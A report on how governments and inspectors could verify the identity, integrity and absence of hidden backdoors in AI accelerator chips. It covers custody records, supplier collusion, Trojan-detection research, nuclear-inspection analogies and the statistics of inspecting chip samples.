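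A bill of materials is a simpler document that lists what a product contains. The hardware version lists physical parts and usually their suppliers, and the software version lists code. If researchers discover a flaw in one component, the owner can use the list to quickly find the affected machines. But by itself the list shows only what the supplier declared, and a supplier that hid a component would presumably leave it off the list.

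### Custody, foundries and factory inspections

Chain of custody is a record of everyone who held a part, from the factory to its present owner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies document each time components are transferred or stored along the AI chip supply chain. They also propose a chip registry, like the one IAPS recommends for location checks, and think it could be ready in less than a year. An unexplained gap in the record is a good reason to inspect a chip more closely. A complete record is weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with the chip, because people can falsify a log or open a box between entries.

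Shared methods for tracing individual chips are still under development. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) lists workshops on the subject and a "Phase 0" chip-traceability effort linked to the industry association SEMI.

A trusted foundry is a factory that a government has accredited to make sensitive chips, usually after checking its owners, staff and handling of designs. The US defence department has long used such factories. This approach helps less with AI accelerators because few factories can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that most AI chips use versions of a five-nanometre process from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which probably only two or three plants support. In a treaty between rivals, one side's accreditation would also give the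 other little assurance.

Inspectors could instead watch the factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make the newest AI chips, few enough to monitor continuously with inspectors, cameras and employee interviews. A small group of experts from each country would review the chip designs for backdoors, then check that a few finished chips, chosen at random, match the approved design. The experts would work under strict security to protect trade secrets.

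Other proposals differ mainly in how much of the process they cover. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests checking that factories make only authorised designs and that new chips contain the required governance features. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start with the production of memory and processor dies, then follow them through packaging, testing and server assembly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a version based on arms control, with measuring instruments on the production line and checks on everything that enters or leaves the factory. It also considers inspecting the chip-making machines, but warns that this could be much harder and expose more secrets.

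Records from factory monitoring are the strongest of these because the verifier's own people create them. They can't cover the millions of accelerators already made, and they don't show what happened to a chip after it left the last monitored site.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whose honesty it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Someone labelled the part with this number | Whoever applied the label |
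| Signature from a device key | The device holds a key that the designer certified | The designer and whoever loaded the key |
| Factory fingerprint | The chip behaves like the one on record | Whoever made the record |
| Platform certificate | The computer reports the parts on its maker's list | The computer's maker |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier says it used | The supplier |
| Custody log | Who says they held the chip, and when | Every company in the log |
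| Foundry accreditation | The factory passed an assessment | The assessor and the factory's staff |
| Factory monitoring | The chip came from a production line that inspectors watched | The inspectors, and the designer unless they reviewed the design |

### When suppliers work together

Checking one company's records against another's helps only if the two companies are not colluding. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) examine collusion in a NIST white paper, *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. They divide a chip's life into eight stages: concept, design, integration of parts from different sources, manufacturing, testing, provisioning (loading keys and other data), use, and end of life.

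On one scale from 0 to 10, the threat of a hardware Trojan is 10 if the chip's designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. The designer is therefore the most dangerous of the three. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that ordinary tests will almost never set off, whereas a manufacturer has to add extra circuits to a finished layout, and these are easier to find.

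These scores are judgements about how the threats rank. A threat scored 8 is worse than one scored 6, but Rekhi and colleagues do not say by how much. They also assume that more colluders would insert more Trojans, making it more likely that at least one escapes detection, but a cautious group might insert just one.

Testing is also a critical stage, because a dishonest or compromised test company could approve chips it never properly examined. A clean test report therefore gives a verifier little added assurance if the tester might be working with the manufacturer.

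Rekhi and colleagues leave provisioning out of the Trojan analysis because nobody can add a Trojan circuit at that stage. But provisioning matters a great deal for identity, since a dishonest employee there might copy the keys. Their end-of-life stage also matters because, as they note, discarded chips often end up in new hardware. A recycled accelerator could have a genuine device key but a long period of use missing from its records.

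Collusion can greatly reduce the confidence that a chip's records give a verifier. Suppose three companies each keep a record, and a substituted chip has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If the records are independent, the chip has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three. If all three companies copied their entries from the same false file, the chance is still 10%.

### A returned GPU whose records agree

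Suppose a regulator asks a cloud company to send back one H200. The serial number matches the sales record. The GPU signs a fresh random number, and its certificate traces back to Nvidia. The server's component list includes this GPU, and the custody log has no gaps. These checks are good evidence against a crude fake or a clerical mistake, but several things could still be wrong.

As with location checks, a copy of the key might exist elsewhere. The device might also be a substitute containing a key taken from the original. A fingerprint of the original chip could expose the substitution, but only if someone recorded it at the factory before the sale and the fingerprinting method stayed stable over the years between the sale and the inspection.

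The GPU could be the original and still have been altered. The inspector would read the firmware from the board's flash memory, check the settings stored in the fuses, and look for signs that someone had opened the package. If the cloud company had changed the GPU and restored it before sending it back, the inspector might still find nothing.

The records might also be less independent than they look. The registry may have taken its entry from the cloud company, and the custody log may come from a reseller that relied on the same paperwork. The regulator could check both against records obtained directly from Nvidia, the shipping company and customs.

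Finally, the GPU might have contained a hidden circuit since it was made. In that case the serial number, key, fingerprint and custody log would all be genuine, because this is the chip that the factory produced and registered. The inspector would have to examine the silicon to find the circuit.

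## Can inspection show that a chip has no hidden function?

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI GPU that the company sold in China. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip and to submit supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a system. The regulator was mainly worried that someone could track the chips or shut them down remotely.

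Neither side published technical evidence. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Both concern what Nvidia could build or might have to build, rather than what the H20 contains. The Star's *Nvidia denies back-door features in its H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator named no source for its concerns.

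Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In a blog post the following month, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia called such backdoors a gift to hackers and said that security should rest on internal testing and independent validation. The post includes no test results, design documents or outside review of the H20.

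Geopolitechs contrasts the summons, which is neither a penalty nor a formal review, with the full Chinese security review that the US memory maker Micron failed in 2023, after which it lost customers among operators of critical infrastructure. The H20 inquiry does not appear to have gone that far, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that the inquiry cast doubt on possible sales of the more powerful H200.

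Nvidia later sold chips of that generation in China. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article from Chinese state media, reports that the company shipped $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, then announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped. Chinese companies still use H20s. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have published a finding. The sales are little evidence either way, because they depend heavily on trade policy in both countries.

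Nvidia's location software, released after the summons, doesn't settle whether its chips have hidden functions either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that such software is not a backdoor, because a backdoor is hidden and undocumented, whereas the chip's owner would know about the software and control it. An inspector can examine a function that the designer has declared, but the Chinese regulator was asking about functions that Nvidia had not declared, so Nvidia would have had to prove that there were none.

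### A faithful copy of a bad design

Comparing a chip with its layout file can reveal what a foundry changed, although the published trials missed some changes and raised many false alarms. If the verifier distrusts the designer, even an error-free comparison is not enough to rule out a hidden function.

A designer describes a chip in code, which design software turns first into a netlist (the list of gates and connections) and then into a layout for the foundry. If the code makes the chip stop working when it receives a certain number, the circuit for this will be in the netlist, the layout and the finished silicon. An inspector who compares them will find no mismatch, which shows that the chip matches its design but not that the design has no hidden function.

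In an appendix to their RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues describe what a verifier would need in this situation. Someone must disclose the relevant parts of the design. The verifier must then confirm that the disclosed design is the one in use, search it thoroughly for weaknesses, and have any weaknesses fixed or find a way around them. This applies to software and firmware as well as hardware, since a backdoor in any of them could be enough.

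| Layer | How to confirm the disclosed design is in use | What to do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and other software | Secure boot | Update the software |
| Firmware | Secure boot, and possibly scanning the memory that stores it | Update the firmware, unless the flaw is in the boot ROM |
| Hardware | Take apart and image a random sample, or watch the chips being made | Stop using the chip, revoke its keys or verify compliance another way |

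Baker and colleagues mark the hardware checks as technically ambitious, along with all the ways of searching a design for weaknesses, including mathematical proof, attacks by hired experts and ordinary test cases.

False performance figures, which would distort any estimate of how much computing a chip's owner has done, are easier to check for than a backdoor. The verifier could get a rough answer by comparing the chip with known devices. For a precise answer, it could scan the circuits to work out how many operations the chip performs per clock cycle, then measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

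### Why running tests cannot settle it

An inspector can find a hidden function that reacts to common inputs by running the chip on many inputs and looking for unexpected behaviour. But a designer can make the function react to only one particular 64-bit number, and there are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible numbers, too many to test.

Trying every possible trigger value at a billion per second would take about 585 years, and a full day of testing would have roughly one chance in 210,000 of finding the trigger. A thousand chips working together could finish in seven months, but every extra bit in the trigger would double the time. The inspector would also have to know where to enter the value and recognise its effect. A clean test is therefore good evidence that the chip has no carelessly designed backdoor, but almost no evidence that it lacks a well-designed one.

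Testers can do much better than random guessing if they know which conditions are both rare and useful as triggers. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, tried this for off-the-shelf processors, whose buyers have neither the design nor a chip they know to be clean. The method borrows knowledge from a different processor with a public design:

1. The researchers run ordinary programs on a simulation of the public design and note which internal signals are rarely active.
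2. A language model describes what each signal means. For example, one rare event is an attempt to read memory at a misaligned address.
3. The language model writes a short program to cause that event. If the program fails, the model receives the error report and tries again.
4. The researchers run the finished programs on the processor they want to test.

Their public design was mor1kx Cappuccino, a small open-source processor. They tested two others: Marocchino, which accepts the same instructions but is organised differently inside, and PicoRV32, which accepts a similar but not identical set of instructions. In the table, an event is rare if the signal was in its less common state, or changed value, at most 5% of the time.

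| Target | Rare events | Events triggered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marocchino: fetching instructions | 78 | 62 | 79% |
| Marocchino: decoding instructions | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino: arithmetic | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Marocchino: reading and writing memory | 107 | 85 | 79% |
| Marocchino: control | 86 | 74 | 86% |
| PicoRV32: whole processor | 101 | 86 | 85% |

The programs triggered 253 of 304 rare events (83%) across all of Marocchino. Hasan and colleagues also looked at triggers that need several rare events in combination. Coverage of these ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that handle decoding and arithmetic.

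These are good results for testers who wrote their programs without using any knowledge of the target's design. But the percentages count possible triggers, not Trojans found. The researchers did not hide working Trojans in the processors and search for them. They also measured coverage by watching signals inside simulated targets. An inspector could run the same programs on a finished chip but couldn't watch those signals, so they would not know which events had occurred. They would also still have to notice if a hidden function had switched on.

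The 5% threshold also covers events far more common than one particular 64-bit number. COVERT can target a misaligned memory address because a language model can use the event's meaning, but a secret number chosen at random has no meaning to use. Hasan and colleagues expect coverage to fall if the target has features missing from the public design, such as memory protection or error correction. The study did not include an accelerator, which would have a great many such features.

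### Searching the design instead of the chip

If the designer discloses the netlist, the verifier can search it for suspicious circuits without having to trigger them. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, describe software that does this on large designs without needing a clean version for comparison.

The software rewrites the circuit using only two-input AND gates and marks the connections that invert their signals. This removes differences that come only from the designer's choice of cells. A machine-learning model then learns which connection patterns are normal for that design. Most circuits on a chip repeat many times, while a Trojan's trigger usually links parts of the chip in an unusual way. The software ranks the gates from most to least unusual, and a person examines those at the top.

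Popryho and colleagues tested it on public Trojan benchmarks and on eleven designs modelled on industrial chips, the largest with 9.87 million gates in this rewritten form. They report that Trojan gates were clearly distinguishable from ordinary ones. Running time grows roughly in proportion to circuit size, much more slowly than with many earlier methods.

Even at ten transistors per gate, the compute die of a Rubin accelerator would have 1,700 times as many gates as the largest design in the test. Examining only the most unusual 0.1% would still mean checking about 17 million gates. Unusual gates are often harmless, because circuits that save power by pausing parts of a chip, or that help the factory test it, also switch rarely and have odd connections.

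Popryho and colleagues also assume that the attacker is a supplier who inserts a Trojan into a design without changing its specification. A dishonest chip designer controls the specification and could include a harmful function as an ordinary, well-integrated part of the chip. The software might still flag such a function, but the experiments do not show how often.

### Trusting only a small part of the chip

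A designer could make the problem manageable by showing only that one small security module works as described, rather than that the whole accelerator has no hidden function. Baker and colleagues allow for this when they write that a verifier has to check the hardware, "or at least the hardware security module". Each security block in Petrie's off-switch proposal, for example, is small enough for people to study closely.

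This helps a verifier that wants to rely on a signature or a usage count. The verifier needs to know that the module protects its key and signs only true statements. It also has to rule out a decoy and make sure that the rest of the chip can't send the module false information. For instance, if the module counts operations, a path around the counter would make even a correctly working module report a false total.

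A narrower claim does not reassure an owner who fears remote shutdown. A circuit that stops the chip could be anywhere on the die, so showing that the security module had no hidden function would not have answered the Chinese regulator's question.

### Open designs and formal proof

Anyone can study an open design, and several open roots of trust already exist, but publication alone does not make a design safe. Baker and colleagues point out that people have examined the Linux operating system for decades and still found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Linux has millions of lines of code, while some hypervisors, the programs that keep customers apart on a shared computer, have only tens of thousands. A security expert told the researchers that one of these hypervisors would be suitable even for high-stakes uses, at least after extensive auditing.

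Formal verification goes further than reading by using mathematical proof to show that a design obeys a written rule for every possible input. Suppose a circuit should open a lock only when it receives a valid signature, but the designer has added a second path that opens it when a 64-bit input equals a secret number. A tester would have to guess the number. A proof program analyzes the circuit for any input that opens the lock without a valid signature. In this simple case, the program can find the secret number without trying every value because the number is part of the circuit.

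The altered circuit passes if the rule requires that the lock open for a valid signature but not that it stay shut otherwise. Popryho and colleagues make the same point about whole chips. Formal verification can replace a clean reference only if the specification covers everything the chip is allowed to do, which is possible only for restricted kinds of design. They conclude that formal verification cannot show that a chip has no Trojans anywhere.

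For a small module, a complete specification is more realistic. A software precedent is seL4, an operating system published in 2009 with a proof that its code meets its specification. Baker and colleagues say such work has had little funding, partly because companies face low penalties for weak security. It also takes a lot of skilled labour, though they expect advances in AI to reduce the cost.

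A proof about a design file also doesn't cover the finished chip, so the inspector still has to compare the two. Checks on the logic alone could miss analogue circuits, which respond to varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Baker and colleagues therefore want the layout comparison to confirm that nobody has added any.

### Moving the check to another device

The verifier could also avoid relying on the accelerator. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of separate device that might check how chips are used. A network tap would intercept the data passing between accelerators and check it against the work the prover declared. Analogue sensors, such as power meters, would help estimate how much computing the chips had done. Specialists from both sides would examine the devices before installation.

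A separate device can be simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can put security before speed. A verifier that owns the device can also choose its supplier. The verifier could run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers, and a backdoor in one would produce a result that disagreed with the rest, unless the suppliers had coordinated. Some versions could be added to accelerators already in use, which would be expensive to replace.

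The approach makes some hidden functions matter less, because the evidence no longer comes from the accelerator. It does not show that the accelerator has no hidden function, and it does not reduce the owner's fear of remote shutdown.

Most of this equipment has yet to be built. Baker and colleagues list as open problems how to design suitable taps and sensors and how to tell from intercepted traffic whether a group of chips ran only the declared work. In 2024, one grant programme gave $4.1 million for research on this general type of hardware. Some plans also need a small trusted cluster to repeat parts of the declared work. That cluster would need its own AI chips, and inspectors would still have to show that this smaller set of chips had no hidden function.

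### Old processors for nuclear inspections

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than thirty years. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors may want to confirm that the warhead is real by measuring its radiation. A full measurement would reveal design secrets, so researchers have tried to build an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement but displays only pass or fail.

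The host country needs to know that the device will not leak the measurement, and the inspectors need to know that the host has not rigged it. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who builds the device and controls the inspection "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that most earlier prototypes used complex electronics or commercial software. One ran Windows XP, and none won the confidence of both sides. Kütt and Glaser's prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors.

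Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a chip as old as the 6502: it has very little spare capacity to hide anything in, and it is implausible that its makers planted a backdoor in the 1970s to defeat an inspection system that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, recovered its complete circuit and built working copies out of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other processor may be better understood at that level.

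The prototype records about 262,000 gamma rays in two to three minutes and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the counts with a template, which is a stored measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in group i for the inspected item, and Tᵢ is the template's count for that group. If the template has 10,000 counts in a group and the new measurement has 10,100, that group adds 1 to the total. A measurement of 10,500 would add 25. The item fails if the sum over all 12 groups is above an agreed threshold.

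Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to it to make the false item. They measured each 150 times, and the scores for the two did not overlap. The experiment shows that a 1-megahertz processor can tell the two items apart, but the test used laboratory sources, not warheads, and no one tried to cheat.

The researchers still had to show that the device's chip was a genuine 6502. They planned to look into high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or ways to confirm the chip's age and origin. A verifier would therefore still need to physically inspect a chip, but it would be small enough to examine completely, and both sides would already know its design.

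An accelerator can't gain trust in the same way. Rubin's compute silicon has about 80 million times as many transistors as a 6502. Its designers also knew that governments were interested in tracking and controlling AI chips, so the argument from age does not apply. An accelerator old enough for that argument to apply would be too slow for the work the rules are meant to cover.

The idea works better for separate measuring devices, but only if they process little data. The Apple IIe takes about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, or at most 20,000 per second. That might be enough for readings from a power meter. It is far too slow for the traffic between thousands of accelerators, so a network tap would need modern electronics, and both sides would need another reason to trust them.

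### Who pays for disclosure

A verifier can't search a design that it hasn't seen, and the chip's designer would bear most of the harm from disclosing it. Nvidia would have had to give the Chinese regulator its most valuable trade secrets to answer it fully. Chinese companies, including Huawei, make competing chips, and The Star reports that several of them had just formed an alliance to promote Chinese processors. In a treaty inspection, the prover might be a data-centre operator that had only bought the chips, but the disclosure would still expose the designer's secrets.

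Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it looks, because customers might value a chip more if outsiders had checked its security, and because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' design information. But a company is unlikely to accept past theft as a reason to disclose the rest. Inspecting a small security module would expose much less than inspecting a whole accelerator, and a module with an open design would have no secrets to expose.

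Some technology could also let a verifier check a design without seeing all of it. But Baker and colleagues note that the verifier would need other reasons to trust the software and hardware that ran the check. A separate monitoring device avoids most disclosure of the accelerator's design, but it puts the prover's models and data at risk, because they would pass through equipment that a rival had helped to choose.

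## What does inspecting a sample say about all the chips?

Inspectors cannot take every chip apart, because that would destroy the owner's whole stock. On-site inspections do no damage, and Avellar and Grunewald call them effective but labour-intensive and costly. They also say that BIS, the US export-control agency, has a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect this would not fully close the gap in resources. Inspectors therefore examine some of the chips and draw conclusions about the rest.

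Even a perfect inspection of a sample can't show that every chip in the fleet is unaltered. Plant inspectors face the same limit when they check shipments for pests. NAPPO, the North American plant protection organisation, says sampling can show, with a known level of confidence, that the infested share is below some threshold, but can never prove that a pest is absent.

### How many chips to inspect

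For a large fleet, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

If f is the share of chips that someone has altered and s is the chance that an inspection catches an altered chip, each randomly chosen chip has an f × s chance of being both altered and caught. The chance that inspecting n randomly chosen chips catches no altered ones is therefore (1 − f × s)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% of the chips are altered and the inspection never misses one. The chance of finding no altered chips is 99% after inspecting one chip and about 98% after two. It first falls below 5% after 299, so the inspector needs to check 299 chips to have 95% confidence of finding at least one altered chip. If the inspection catches only 90% of altered chips, the inspector needs to check 332. If the inspection never misses one but only 0.1% of the chips are altered, the number rises to 2,995.

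| Share of chips altered | s = 1 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 59 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 | 598 | 29,956 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 | 5,990 | 299,572 |

The formula does not include fleet size. As long as the sample is a small part of the fleet, inspecting 299 chips provides as much information about a fleet of four million accelerators as about one of 100,000.

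If 1% or more of a fleet's chips were altered, inspecting a sample of 299 would find at least one altered chip at least 95% of the time. A clean result does not mean there is a 95% chance that the whole fleet is clean. In a fleet of 100,000, several hundred altered chips could easily remain. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* allows for this in its imagined treaty, under which inspectors would verify that "not many" of the advanced chips at reported locations lack the required features.

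That goal may be enough for rules about very large training runs, because breaking them takes many chips. If a banned run needed 10,000 altered accelerators and the owner had 100,000 in total, 10% would be altered, and perfect inspections of 29 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the 10,000 were spread among four million chips, the inspector would need to check about 1,200 for the same chance.

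The confidence level is also a choice. NAPPO says inspectors commonly use 99% for plants that will be planted and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. If 1% of chips are altered and inspection always detects an alteration, inspectors must sample 459 chips to be 99% confident of finding at least one altered chip, and 69 to have an even chance. An even chance might be enough to deter some owners. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes a prover that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them.

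### The cost of 299 chips

At $30,000 each, 299 H100s would cost about $9 million and 2,995 would cost about $90 million, not including the laboratory work.

The laboratory work is the larger obstacle. A set of 299 Rubin GPUs contains 598 compute dies. Imaging one layer of every die would take a single electron microscope about 2,000 years at the speed at which Puschner and colleagues imaged a 28-nanometre chip in their 2023 trial. At the speed Al Hasan and colleagues were aiming for, it would take about 80 years, and a large laboratory could divide that work among many microscopes. Imaging only one square millimetre of each GPU would take about 15 months per layer at the slower speed.

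An inspector would therefore probably have to accept a much smaller sample. Scher and Thiergart's plan for monitoring factories, for example, calls for testing only a small number of randomly chosen chips. If an inspector tested ten chips and found them all unaltered, the inspector could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of all the chips were altered.

Inspecting ten chips is still very useful if a designer or foundry has put the same change into every chip, because one successful inspection is then enough to reveal it. *TPAD* (2015), which proposes circuits that detect Trojans while a chip is running, argues that a Trojan inserted by compromised design software would probably be in every chip, so destroying a few to inspect them should reveal it.

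A foundry might instead alter only some of the chips. Ashok and colleagues explain that this can still be worthwhile for an attacker if the chips go to a large bank or a military user, where a few altered chips could do a lot of damage. Taking a small sample apart would then not be enough to show that the whole batch is unaltered.

### Misses that a larger sample can't fix

If s is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of detection for any sample size. If s is very low, even a large sample can miss every altered chip. Suppose 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are altered and an inspection catches one altered chip in a thousand. Inspecting the whole fleet would have only a 63% chance of finding any of them, and if the test were destructive, it would destroy all 100,000 chips.

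The formula also assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. This is reasonable if dust on the images hides the altered cell on one chip in ten, since the dust is unlikely to fall in the same place on the next chip. The assumption is wrong if the inspection reliably detects nine kinds of alteration out of ten and always misses the tenth, though s could be given as 0.9 in both cases. If 1% of chips are altered, inspecting 332 gives 95% confidence in the first case. In the second, if all ten kinds are equally likely and every altered chip has the same kind, it gives about 87%, and no sample can give more than 90%.

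Some known limits of electron microscopy are of the second type, such as difficulty detecting swaps between look-alike cells. An attacker who knows the inspector's method can choose such a change, so the average detection rate for randomly placed changes may be a poor estimate of s. Adding a second method that works differently would improve the result more than enlarging the sample.

No one has measured s for a leading accelerator. The 2023 trial found 37 of 40 planted changes, a rate close to 0.9, but the chips it used had far fewer cells than a leading accelerator. An inspector could still use the table to state how good a method would have to be, then test the method on chips with known changes before relying on a clean result.

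If an inspection wrongly flags one clean chip in a thousand, a sample of 299 clean chips has a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. A detection should therefore count only after analysts have confirmed it. They may have to use the images alone, because the layers they would re-examine no longer exist.

### Small batches and a few altered chips

The large-fleet formula treats every draw as if the previous chip had been put back. In a small batch, each clean chip the inspector destroys leaves a higher share of altered chips among the rest. With ten chips, two of them altered, the chance of missing both in a sample of three is:

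8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%

The large-fleet formula gives 51%. The difference disappears as the batch grows.

When only a few chips are altered, the inspector may have to destroy a large part of the batch to find one. *TPAD* gives two examples in which 0.05% of the chips contain a Trojan and destructively inspecting a chip always reveals it. It calculates that 99% confidence of finding an altered chip would require destroying 8% of a batch of 100,000 with 50 altered chips, or 58% of a batch of 10,000 with five. The exact formula gives slightly higher figures, about 9% and 60%. If only one chip in a batch is altered, a 95% chance of finding it requires destroying 95% of the batch.

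*TPAD* also assumes that testing stops at the first Trojan and that the buyer then distrusts the whole batch. A buyer can send a batch back, but a country that finds one altered accelerator in a rival's fleet has a harder decision. That chip could be part of a large violation or the work of one thief, and inspectors can't tell which from the sample alone.

### Random choice, a complete list and no substitution

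These numbers hold only if the verifier chooses the chips at random. If the prover chooses them, it can offer only clean ones. Letting the other side choose has a precedent. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

Inspecting chips at a few randomly chosen sites can miss alterations that a random sample of all the chips would probably catch. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators spread evenly over 50 data centres, and 1,000 altered ones are all at the same site. A random sample of 300 chips from the whole company has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If inspectors instead pick five sites at random and check 60 chips at each, they have only a 10% chance of visiting the site with the altered chips. Visiting fewer sites saves travel,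 but checking more chips at each one does little to raise the chance of finding the altered ones.

The verifier also needs a complete list of the chips to sample from. If the owner leaves altered chips off the list, they can't be selected, and a clean sample is no evidence about them. Shavit therefore wants countries that produce chips to monitor the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips and under-report their total. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features that Shavit's plan needs, and governments might not be able to find them all. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could help with the search.

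US law may soon provide part of such a list for exported chips. Rehman points out that the March 2026 draft of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the draft should require this, because the records could later help inspectors verify a treaty.

Finally, the chip that reaches the laboratory must be the one the verifier selected, unchanged since its selection. If an owner replaced or restored half of the altered chips before inspection, s would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, and the sample needed at f = 1% would rise from 332 to 665. If the owner always succeeded, s would be zero. Giving the owner little notice makes this harder, as does having the verifier's own staff remove and carry the chips.

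The same problem arises between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present at each declared data centre. They would add cameras and controls around the site if visits were too infrequent to catch someone moving chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems regularly check that nearby systems are still present. Moving one unnoticed would require moving the whole group, although the check would not reveal where the group was.

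### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience using sampling to check whether countries have secretly removed nuclear material from civilian sites. The operator of a site first declares what it holds, and the IAEA groups similar items into strata. Inspectors measure a sample from each stratum and compare the results with the declaration. As *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains, a difference above a set threshold counts as an alarm, and the inspectors then look for its cause.

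The IAEA starts from the amount of material that would matter, which it calls a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. It then works out how many items an operator would have to falsify to obtain that amount, and takes a large enough sample to have a good chance of finding at least one of them. The usual formula is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items in the stratum, d is the number of falsified items that would add up to a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium each. An operator would have to empty eight of them to divert a significant quantity, so an inspector who wants a 95% chance of detection must check 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/8)), or 63 containers. The formula is a close approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that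 the exact method gives either the same sample size or one that is smaller by at most three items.

An agreement on accelerators could work the same way if the parties first decided how many altered chips would matter. If that number were 1,000, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips from a fleet of 100,000 but about 12,000 from a fleet of four million, because 1,000 chips are a much smaller share of the larger fleet.

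The IAEA also has to consider different ways of cheating. An operator could empty a few containers, take part of the contents of more, or take a little from many. Inspectors can find an empty container with a quick, crude measurement, but they need a precise one to find a small loss. The IAEA calculates the chance of detection for a range of these strategies and reports the lowest. For accelerators, inspectors might similarly check serial numbers on many chips, read the flash memory on fewer, and take apart a handful.

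The IAEA and its partners have also tested what happens when their assumptions fail. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the assumption that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of material. If some contain more, an operator can reach a significant quantity by falsifying fewer items, so a sample is less likely to include one of them. A fleet that mixes old and new accelerators would have the same problem, since an owner could alter only the fastest. Sampling each model separately would help. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation*, by researchers at the IAEA and three US institutions, simulated inspections with realistic measurement errors and diversions of up to two significant quantities.

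Inspectors of accelerators could copy the IAEA's statistical methods fairly easily, but they lack its knowledge of measurement errors. The agency's statistical manual (IAEA, 1982) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which repeat from one measurement to the next. Laboratories can estimate both kinds of error for nuclear instruments by measuring known samples. Nobody has done the equivalent for detecting alterations to a leading accelerator.

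### Pings or visits for finding smuggled chips

In 2026, CSET compared the cost of physical inspections and ping-based location checks, the only two methods that met all its criteria. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

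Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain, so any forecast of the number of chips detected is too. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. But the ranking was the same in every scenario, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one guess. The ranking still comes from a model rather than a field trial, and it could be wrong if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption.

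The result is plausible because a server can ping the same chip repeatedly and cheaply, while each visit needs people on site. Pings can also cover the whole fleet, so inspectors don't have to rely on a sample.

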